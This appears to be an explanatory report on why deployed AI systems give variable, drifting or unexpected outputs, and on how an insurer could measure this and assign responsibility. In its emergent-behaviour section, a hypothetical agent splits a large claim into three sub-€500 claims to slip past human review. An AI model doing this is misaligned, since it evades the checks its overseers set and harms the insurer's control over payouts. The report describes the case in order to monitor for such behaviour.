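# Output variability, drift and emergent behaviour in deployed AI systems: measurement, monitoring and responsibility

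## How an AI system's output can be uncertain

An AI system is software built around a trained model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output or a set of probabilities. Organisations use such systems to answer customers, write code, screen applications and settle insurance claims. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so when it goes wrong someone can usually find the faulty rule. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there is no such rule to find. The system's output in a given case may also depend on chance, on changes in the world since training, and on another company's software.

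Insurance claims are a good place to observe uncertain output because insurers already automate them. Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Software extracts the text of an uploaded invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and human experts handle doubtful cases. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Those insurers named inaccurate output as the top risk. They also rely heavily on outside providers, so much of what can go wrong is in another company's product.

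Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for household claims. The assistant reads a customer's description of the damage, looks up the policy and outputs one word: pay, refer or reject. "Refer" sends the claim to a human claims handler.

### The model, the system and the parties

The language model is only one part of the assistant. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction. In the insurer's system, the other components are the written instructions, the settings, the policy database, the look-up tool, and the software and hardware that run the model. A change to any of these may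 change the assistant's decisions, even if the model stays the same.

In the AlienChat case in China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

A developer trained the language model behind the insurer's assistant, and a supplier serves it through an API, the interface through which one organisation's software sends requests to a model that another runs. The insurer is the deployer because it wrote the instructions, connected the database and put the assistant into use. The claims handler who reads the verdicts is the user, and the result affects the claimant.

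*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the relationships among about 9,700 organisations, extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. It describes the real supply chain as a network with loops, where a firm can be upstream of one partner and downstream of another. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

Sources also define "deployer" differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose and "user" for the business that then runs it, so the insurer in their example might be a user. Under the AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the same insurer is a deployer. It may well be a "provider" too, since that term covers an organisation that develops an AI system and puts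 it into service under its own name. A contract that uses "deployer" without defining it could therefore lead to a dispute.

### From scores to a decision

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

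$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. A small $T$ widens the gaps between the scores, and a large $T$ narrows them.

In a simplified example, a model handling a claim for a burst pipe has only three possible tokens. "Pay" scores 2, "refer" scores 1 and "reject" scores 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the middle row below. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

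| Temperature | Pay | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Another piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so it always returns "pay" for the burst pipe claim. Sampling draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose the token. At temperature 1, a number below about 0.67 selects "pay", one from there to 0.91 selects "refer", and a higher one selects "reject". In 1,000 runs of the same claim, about 90 end in rejection at temperature 1 and about 16 at temperature 0.5.

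Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a similar example for a refund desk. Given fixed inputs and controlled numerical conditions, the model computes the same scores each time. The decoder adds the randomness, which repeats if someone fixes the pseudo-random seed. They also warn against reading too much into "temperature zero", which usually means greedy decoding. The output can still change if the database changes, the supplier updates the model, or tiny numerical differences in the serving software flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

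Small differences in output grow because each chosen token becomes part of the context the model uses to score the next one. In a chatbot, this may change the wording, but in an agent (a system that uses a model to call tools and take actions), a difference of a few tokens can change the action, for example from looking up an order to escalating the case.

Each of these percentages, including the 67%, is the weight the model puts on a word, not the chance that paying is *correct*. Someone has to check that weight against real outcomes. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, did this kind of checking for warranty claims. They adapted a small language model to millions of past claims and had it propose the repair. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, the proposal was nearly identical to the repair on record. A claims handler can't identify the other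 fifth from a softmax probability alone.

A classifier gives each case a label or a score, such as 0.71 for suspected fraud, and in ordinary use the same claim gets the same score every time. Chance still affects the scores through training, which usually begins from random starting values. Some methods also switch off random parts of the network as it learns, a technique called dropout that is normally disabled in use. Two training runs on the same claims can therefore produce two classifiers, one scoring a customer's claim at 0.69 and the other at 0.71. If the insurer investigates every claim that scores above 0.70, chance in training determines whether it investigates that customer. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, therefore count a system as stochastic if chance plays a part at any stage, whether or not its users can see any variation.

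### What more data can fix

Researchers usually split uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the cases themselves, which no amount of data can remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which enough data would remove under the standard definition.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model chosen. Two customers may send in identical forms, one honestly and one not, and a model given only the forms cannot tell them apart. A model that is also given photographs can distinguish some of these cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model may resolve uncertainty that is irreducible under a simpler one.

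Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample that can be illustrated with an insurer whose past claims all come from houses. The insurer starts to cover houseboats, and whether it should pay for their burst pipes depends on a fact that no house claim reveals. Another million house claims would leave its model just as uncertain about this, although in the idealised version one settled houseboat claim would resolve it. More data therefore reduces this kind of uncertainty only if the data come from a different source.

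This matters in practice because insurers, by default, get more of the same kind of data. If houseboats make up one claim in 10,000, a model will learn almost nothing about them from a sample of 1,000 ordinary claims. Engineers often estimate the uncertainty caused by gaps in a model's knowledge by training several copies and measuring how far they disagree, but Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

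### Four sources of uncertainty

**Variability** is the production of different outputs from what looks like the same input. For example, a customer might claim for a burst pipe and be rejected, then send the same form the next day and be paid. Much variation is harmless, such as a reworded letter that says the same thing, but it is a failure when the decision changes even though the claim is the same.

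**Opacity** is the difficulty of establishing why a model produced a particular output, even with full access to the model. When the customer with the burst pipe complains, the insurer asks the assistant why it rejected the claim. The assistant replies that the damage predates the policy, but when a claims handler corrects the dates and reruns the claim, the assistant rejects it again. Reed and colleagues note that a language model will readily produce a plausible explanation that may have no connection to the truth. Opacity leaves the insurer unable to defend the decision or fix its cause, though it did not itself lead to the rejection.

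**Drift** is change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's own behaviour. The insurer's fraud classifier was trained on data from years when a €900 bill for an emergency plumber was suspicious. As prices rise, €900 becomes normal, but the classifier keeps flagging honest people. This is concept drift, because the correct answer for the same input has changed. If the supplier had instead replaced the language model without announcing it, the system's behaviour would have drifted even with no change in the inputs or the correct answers.

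**Emergent behaviour** is behaviour that nobody specified and that nobody predicted from the system's parts or from earlier tests. Suppose the insurer pays claims under €500 without human review and tells an agent to settle claims quickly. The agent splits a €1,400 claim for a flooded kitchen into three claims under €500, and all three are paid without review. Nobody told the agent to split claims. In the terms of Reed and colleagues, the insurer set the goal and the agent was free to choose the means. The conditions for such behaviour already exist in real claims systems. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven specialised agents working on one claim, with a person making the final payout decision.

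Variability is the easiest of the four to test before release. The insurer can run a few hundred old claims through a fixed version many times and count how often the verdict changes. Rare oddities are harder to detect. Chien and Danks imagine a system that produces something unusual once in 10,000 outputs, and 1,000 independent test runs would miss it about nine times in ten. The insurer can also test opacity before release by trying to explain a sample of verdicts and checking how often the explanations hold up, but the results are of little help in judging whether a particular verdict that ends up in court can be explained.

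Drift in live claims can be detected only once the system is in use, because engineers can simulate a price rise but cannot observe next year's prices. Trials with several agents and realistic tools will catch some emergent behaviour, but the rest will appear only when the system deals with real customers and real money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only through deployment. That seems right, and it is a reason to monitor systems in use as well as test them. Allianz, for example, uses dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes.

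### Attribution before any harm

Ex ante attribution means deciding, before any harm occurs, which party will be responsible for which kind of failure. This is difficult because the parties know that some failures will occur, but not which ones, when, or who will contribute to them.

The insurer can budget for chance errors because their total is predictable, even though no one can tell in advance which customers they will affect. If the assistant handles 100,000 valid claims a year and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly rejected, the insurer can expect about 1,000 wrong rejections and will almost certainly see between 900 and 1,100. A model update can invalidate this estimate because it can change the decisions on thousands of claims in the same way overnight.

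When several firms contribute to an AI system, it is hard to tell which of them caused an error. If an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, the causes may include sparse training data at the developer, an update at the supplier, a careless instruction at the insurer and a claims handler who approved the rejection without proper checking. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business at the end of the supply chain may not know the risks it has taken on. Firms upstream may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the components interact, in which case it did not exist until someone combined them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that it is difficult to prove each firm's share of the cause after harm has occurred.

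The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, that contractual warranties, indemnities and limits on liability typically decide how far up the supply chain a loss can be passed. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a customer will typically treat an AI-made coding error like a human one, for which the vendor pays. Vendors respond that AI output can be probabilistic, and that the customer may have supplied bad data or skipped the human review that the contract required. Both arguments have merit, and deciding which is right in a given case requires facts that someone has measured or recorded.

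The insurer first tests how much the assistant's verdicts vary, since without that baseline nobody can tell a real change from chance, and then estimates how often the rare and expensive errors occur. Before the first live claim, it decides what to record, because a lost prompt or version number may be impossible to recover. It also decides who monitors which figures and when they must act. Once the assistant is running, the insurer looks for drift in the claims and their outcomes, changes at the supplier, and behaviour that nobody asked for. It will need to make changes in response to what it finds, and each change needs approval, a small trial and a way to undo it. When a failure still occurs, investigators use the records to look for the cause. The terms on who pays must be in place before release, but they depend on all the other work. For example, a clause that makes the supplier responsible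 for unannounced changes is of little use to an insurer that cannot detect them.

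## Measuring how much outputs vary

The insurer's verdicts on the same damage can differ because of random sampling in the decoder, rounding differences in the supplier's computers, the customer's choice of words or, for the fraud classifier, randomness in training. These causes have different remedies, so a single "consistency score" that mixes them is of little use. The insurer can tell them apart by varying one factor at a time.

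### The random draw

At temperature 1, the model in the burst pipe example gave "pay" a probability of 67%, "refer" 24% and "reject" 9%. The probability that two runs give the same verdict is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 51%. A customer who sends the form twice therefore has about a 49% chance of getting two different verdicts. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "pay" rises to 87%, but the chance of a mismatch is still 23%.

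In practice the insurer often can't see these percentages, and the assistant may write a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict, so the insurer has to run the same claim repeatedly and count how often each verdict appears. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked 26 open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 79% of general-knowledge questions consistently, but at a temperature of 1 this fell to 50%. Its accuracy only fell from 64.5% to 61.6%, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. Three larger models were much steadier, answering 87% to 99% of questions consistently.

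Ten repeats are still a crude test of any one claim. At temperature 0.5, the burst pipe claim would pass the nine-out-of-ten rule about 61% of the time.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but it doesn't make a hosted model's outputs repeatable. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, used APIs to ask models to list the faulty lines in a program. Even at temperature zero, identical calls sometimes returned different sets of lines, so the answers differed in substance, not just in phrasing.

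Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a small number can vanish when it is added to a huge one. If 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, then (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, but 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1. The order of addition therefore affects the result. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers that should sum to zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

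A language model computes its scores by adding many numbers together, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores. Two identical requests can therefore get different scores if the order of addition changes between them.

Horace He argues that parallel execution, the usual explanation for this variation, does not account for it in language models. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Yet repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit, even though the GPU is working in parallel and rounding throughout. Some GPU operations do depend on which calculation finishes first, but computing a language model's scores normally uses none of them.

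He's own explanation is that a request's output can depend on how many requests other customers send at the same time. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch to make better use of the GPU. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then combines the partial totals. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one comes first. The server would give the same outputs again if someone replayed the entire stream of requests, but each customer controls only one request in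 the stream.

To test this, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so only the wording differed at that point. He then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The model and prompt were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence for He's explanation, at least on that server.

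A single changed token usually changes the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

Prefix caching, like batching, can change the order of addition. A server that uses it stores its work on the opening of a prompt and reuses that work when another prompt begins the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, so batching could not affect the answers, but they could still diverge because of prefix caching. The insurer's assistant puts the same long instructions in front of every claim, so it is the kind of system for which a supplier would use such a cache.

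### Which outputs are exposed

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports tests of four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one small reasoning model's answers to a standard set of maths problems diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. On a harder set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or about three problems.

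With the 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% of the answers to the standard set diverged. FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so the same researchers built a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. A supplier may also change the number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that for some models such a change can alter the first token, and recommends keeping the format constant as the first step towards repeatable output.

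Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the token probabilities instead of the text. They ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying neighbours and recorded how much each probability moved. The effect was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1. The underlying scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax turns the same wobble into very different changes in probability. With two candidate tokens, a small shift in the gap between their scores moves the probability $p$ of the first by roughly

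$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p) \times \text{shift}$$

A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.1. Numerical noise therefore matters where the model was already undecided. It follows, as Fu and colleagues suggest, that a single run may be enough to estimate how exposed an answer is, provided the supplier returns the probabilities. (Near-ties also help in detecting a changed model.)

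The insurer's assistant has more chances to vary if it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict than if it outputs only a one-token verdict. A near-tie between possible next tokens anywhere in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and perhaps a different verdict. The reasoning may well be worth having, but the insurer should test the version it will use.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more in larger ones. The first group used several GPUs and the second used one, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone settles it, the insurer shouldn't assume that running its tests at night, when the server is quiet, gives either the best or the worst case.

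### The price of repeatable output

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use some of the optimizations that make batching fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's timing test, a small model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers by default. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the default.

Determinism can also slow down requests that don't need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and only one needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and total output fell by 56%. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, then rechecks them in a fixed order of addition and goes back only where the two disagree. More than half of requests never needed to go back. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but controls their batch sizes, and reports 15% to 324%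 more output than batch-invariant inference. These methods reduce the slowdown from determinism, although published measurements of it can be incomplete. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that the benchmarks for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular serving program, ran with the prefix cache switched off.

An organisation that runs its own open-weight model can already try this. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, another widely used serving program, describes a deterministic mode that the operator turns on with one setting. The mode is still in beta and works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open-weight models. According to the page, the model may run more slowly in this mode, and one case isn't supported when a model is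 split across several GPUs. With a fixed seed, even answers sampled at temperature 0.7 repeat exactly. An insurer that uses a supplier's API can't turn the mode on itself, so it can only ask whether the supplier offers it and then check by sending the same claim many times.

### Rewording the claim

Two customers with the same burst pipe will word their messages differently. One might write "pipe burst under sink, kitchen flooded", while the other writes three paragraphs with typos. If the facts are the same, the system should give both customers the same verdict.

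*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a language model's accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Newer models do better, but they still have this problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. They tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025 that their makers have since replaced. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each type.

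| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, altered spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters before or after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. But reasoning may not help much. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss under the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. The results may also understate the harm from paraphrasing, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and probably tidied up the English. A distressed customer with a flooded kitchen is more likely to make typos like those in the first row.

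A small fall in average accuracy can also hide many changed answers, since some go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. For this reason Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correctness into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is its wording. The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how much the answers to the same question vary between right and wrong when its wording changes. Suppose the assistant gets one question right under all ten wordings and another right under five. It is right 15 times out of 20, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The difference between the two questions accounts for 0.0625 of this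 and the wording accounts for 0.125, or two-thirds.

In the tests, wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each wording only once, so an answer that would have changed anyway counts as an effect of wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, used a better design, running each of 262 checked paraphrases four times. Its main results held up, although the paper warns that this doesn't show that all rewordings are harmless.

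### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Chance played a part in training the fraud classifier, but running the same claim again will not reveal its effect. Equally accurate models, such as two trained with different random seeds, can disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Suppose two classifiers each get 9,500 out of 10,000 claims right, so both are 95% accurate. If they make the same 500 mistakes, they never disagree, but if their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 1,000 claims.

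In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how much outputs vary between medical imaging models. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests found a difference in accuracy for only two of the 1,000 models. Yet the share of cases given conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood cell images to 50% in one set of breast ultrasounds.

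The 50% figure counts a case as conflicting if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest. The chance that two given models disagree is much lower, and for well-calibrated models it is roughly equal to their error rate. On the breast ultrasounds, accuracy also differed by up to 16% between some of the models, so "statistically indistinguishable" probably reflects the size of the test as much as the models. The finding still matters to a patient whose diagnosis depends on the seed.

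To separate the sources of randomness, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 models, varying only the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern in each pool. Different starting weights often caused the most disagreement about individual cases. For fine-tuned language models, such as one an insurer trains on its own claims, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) recommends measuring how much the overall score varies and what share of individual predictions stay the same when the seed changes.

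Disagreement between models can be used to decide which cases need expert review. Lockfisch and colleagues ran several models, automated the cases on which their predictions agreed and sent the rest to an expert. This made the automated predictions more accurate and more stable. The insurer could do the same with fraud flags, but it would have to run several classifiers and pay claims handlers to review the cases on which they disagree. This method would not catch errors that all the models share.

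### A protocol for the insurer

The insurer should start with real past claims, because invented ones tend to be too tidy. A random sample will consist mostly of easy claims, so the insurer should add borderline ones, such as those near the €500 limit for payment without review, and reweight the results afterwards. *Explain Your Code* (2026) used a language model to grade students' oral exams, and had it regrade 50 of them, drawn evenly across the range of scores, five times each. The repeats agreed very closely overall, with a correlation of 0.978. In 44 exams all five scores were within 5 points of one another, but in the other six they differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change on one answer could push the average into another band of the score table. A claims system with cut-offs will probably have similar jumps.

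With 300 claims, a reasonable plan would be the following.

| Source of variation | What to change | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Nothing; use the live temperature | 10 per claim |
| Rounding | Nothing; use temperature 0, at busy and quiet hours | 10 per claim |
| Wording | The text of the claim, with the same facts | 5 wordings, 4 runs each |
| Training | The random seed of the fraud classifier | 10 retrained copies, 1 run each |

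The first three rows come to 12,000 calls to the language model. During these runs, the insurer should freeze the policy database and record the model version, because a change in either would look like randomness. The runs at the live temperature also include rounding effects, so the insurer has to compare them with the runs at temperature 0 to see how much variation the random draw adds. Similarly, the insurer should attribute variation between wordings to the wording only to the extent that it exceeds the variation between runs of the same wording.

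The number of repeats needed depends on the question. A claim whose verdict changes in one run out of 20 will show no change in ten runs about 60% of the time. More repeats help to identify such claims, while testing a larger set of claims helps to estimate how common they are. If 24 of the 300 claims change verdict during the test, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 12%. Treating the 3,000 runs as 3,000 separate cases would make the interval far too narrow, since ten runs of one claim are not ten independent claims.

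The insurer also has to decide what counts as a change. Comparing wording is easy but misleading. Jaccard similarity, a common measure, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. "We will pay" scores 0.75 against "We will not pay" but 0 against "Your claim is approved". *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared the texts produced by two small models. At temperature 0.7 nearly every run produced a new text, which gives little information about whether the content changed. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini produced about seven distinct texts per 30 runs (24%), and small changes to the prompt raised this to 57%.

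For a claims assistant, the main measure should be whether the decision changes between runs, which software can check exactly. The insurer should count switches between "pay" and "reject" separately from switches between "pay" and "refer", which usually only cause a delay for the customer. It should also compare the meaning of the letters, because two rejections that give different reasons are a problem if the customer appeals. Someone has to read a sample of the letters or check another model's judgements of them. Differences in wording are mainly useful to engineers, who can find the token at which two runs diverged.

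Before it sees the test results, the insurer should write down how much variation it will accept. Otherwise it will be strongly tempted to accept whatever the test found.

### What determinism does and doesn't solve

There is a good case for making the insurer's system deterministic, which some engineers would say makes most of this testing unnecessary. A customer who sends the same form twice should not get two different decisions, and Pinhanez and colleagues point out that treating identical questions differently can count as deception or discrimination in many countries. Deterministic output also lets engineers reproduce a failure by rerunning the claim, and makes it much easier to tell whether a software change affected anything.

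A consistent answer can still be wrong. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was consistent on 98% of questions at temperature 0.3, and on 18% of all questions it was consistently wrong. If an insurer's deterministic assistant misreads a common policy clause, every customer with the same wording gets the same wrong rejection. With random variation, some of them would be paid, which is unfair in a different way but may alert the insurer to a problem.

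Determinism also doesn't make the assistant stable under rewording. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, and it still lost 6.5 points under the worst typos and spacing changes. Fairness between customers requires the same verdict for the same facts, but determinism guarantees the same output only when the input is exactly the same. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that results may differ on another GPU or software version, so an upgrade can change the answers even if each version is repeatable.

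There are also objections in principle. Chien and Danks argue that hiding randomness from users is not enough to make a system trustworthy, because variation matters a great deal to users in some cases and not at all in others. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and opposes deterministic inference altogether, arguing that variability is essential to how these models work. That seems too strong for a claims desk, where creativity in decisions benefits nobody. But a single repeatable answer hides how close the decision was. If the options are "pay" and "reject", the output is "pay" whether the model gives that answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

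The insurer can get around this by testing with sampling turned on, even if it turns sampling off in deployment. Yuan and colleagues similarly advise researchers who have the resources to sample many times and report the average with error bars, and those limited to a single run at temperature 0 to use FP32. The insurer can then send claims whose verdicts change under sampling or rewording to a claims handler, and process the rest deterministically if the supplier offers that option at a reasonable price.

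## Estimating rare failures before release

A test of 300 claims can show how much the assistant's verdicts vary, but it will usually miss an error that affects one claim in 5,000. The insurer needs a bigger test to look for rare errors, and it needs to know what it can conclude if none appear.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the insurer runs 3,000 valid past claims through the assistant, which rejects none of them. The true error rate may be zero, or it may be small and the insurer got lucky. If the assistant wrongly rejects each claim with an independent probability $p$, it gets all $n$ claims right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

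$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three states that after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The exact bound is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and the approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

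After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day, and the insurer, with 100,000 valid claims a year, would wrongly reject 100 of them. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the insurer would need three million trials without a failure.

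One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.16%, so a single failure is no reason to discard the test. Recognising failures matters more. Reviewers can easily spot the wrong rejection of a valid claim, but a wrong amount in a letter is harder to notice. If they catch only half of the wrong amounts, the bound for that type of failure doubles to 0.2%.

### Correlated tests

As O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes, the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Suppose the insurer got its 3,000 results by running 300 claims ten times each, as in the variability test. If the assistant always gives the same verdict on a given claim, those results amount to only 300 independent trials. The bound is then 3/300, or 1%, which means up to 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day.

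Usually the correlation is only partial. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent trials a correlated sample is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per claim and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same claim. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 results are worth about 545 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.55%. This is only a rough guide, because a test with no failures gives the insurer no data from which to estimate $\rho$.

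*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts. It calculated its error bars by repeatedly resampling the 90 prompts at random, which treats the prompt as the unit of evidence. That is the right approach when some answers are failures, but it doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because every new sample will also contain none. The insurer's best protection is to test many different claims and watch for hidden duplicates, such as 200 claims from the same storm.

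### Average success and consistency

Two assistants can both be right 95% of the time and still be very different to use. Assistant A has a 95% chance of getting any claim right, independently on every attempt. Assistant B always gets the same 95% of claims right and the other 5% wrong. Over eight attempts at each claim, A is right every time on about 66% of claims (0.95⁸), while B is right every time on 95%.

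If the insurer runs each claim three times and takes the majority verdict, A's accuracy rises to 99.3% and B's stays at 95%. Random failures are therefore tolerable where someone can easily retry and tell which attempt worked, as a programmer with good tests can. They are much worse in a job that an agent repeats every night without supervision, because one of the runs will eventually fail.

B's failures are worse for the customers they affect, who get the same wrong answer however often they resubmit. But if those customers have something in common, such as owning a houseboat, the insurer can send all their claims to a claims handler. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if the unpredictable ones are rare. It adds that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable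 failures may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

Researchers measure the difference with two quantities. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t p_t^k$$

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all $k$ succeed.

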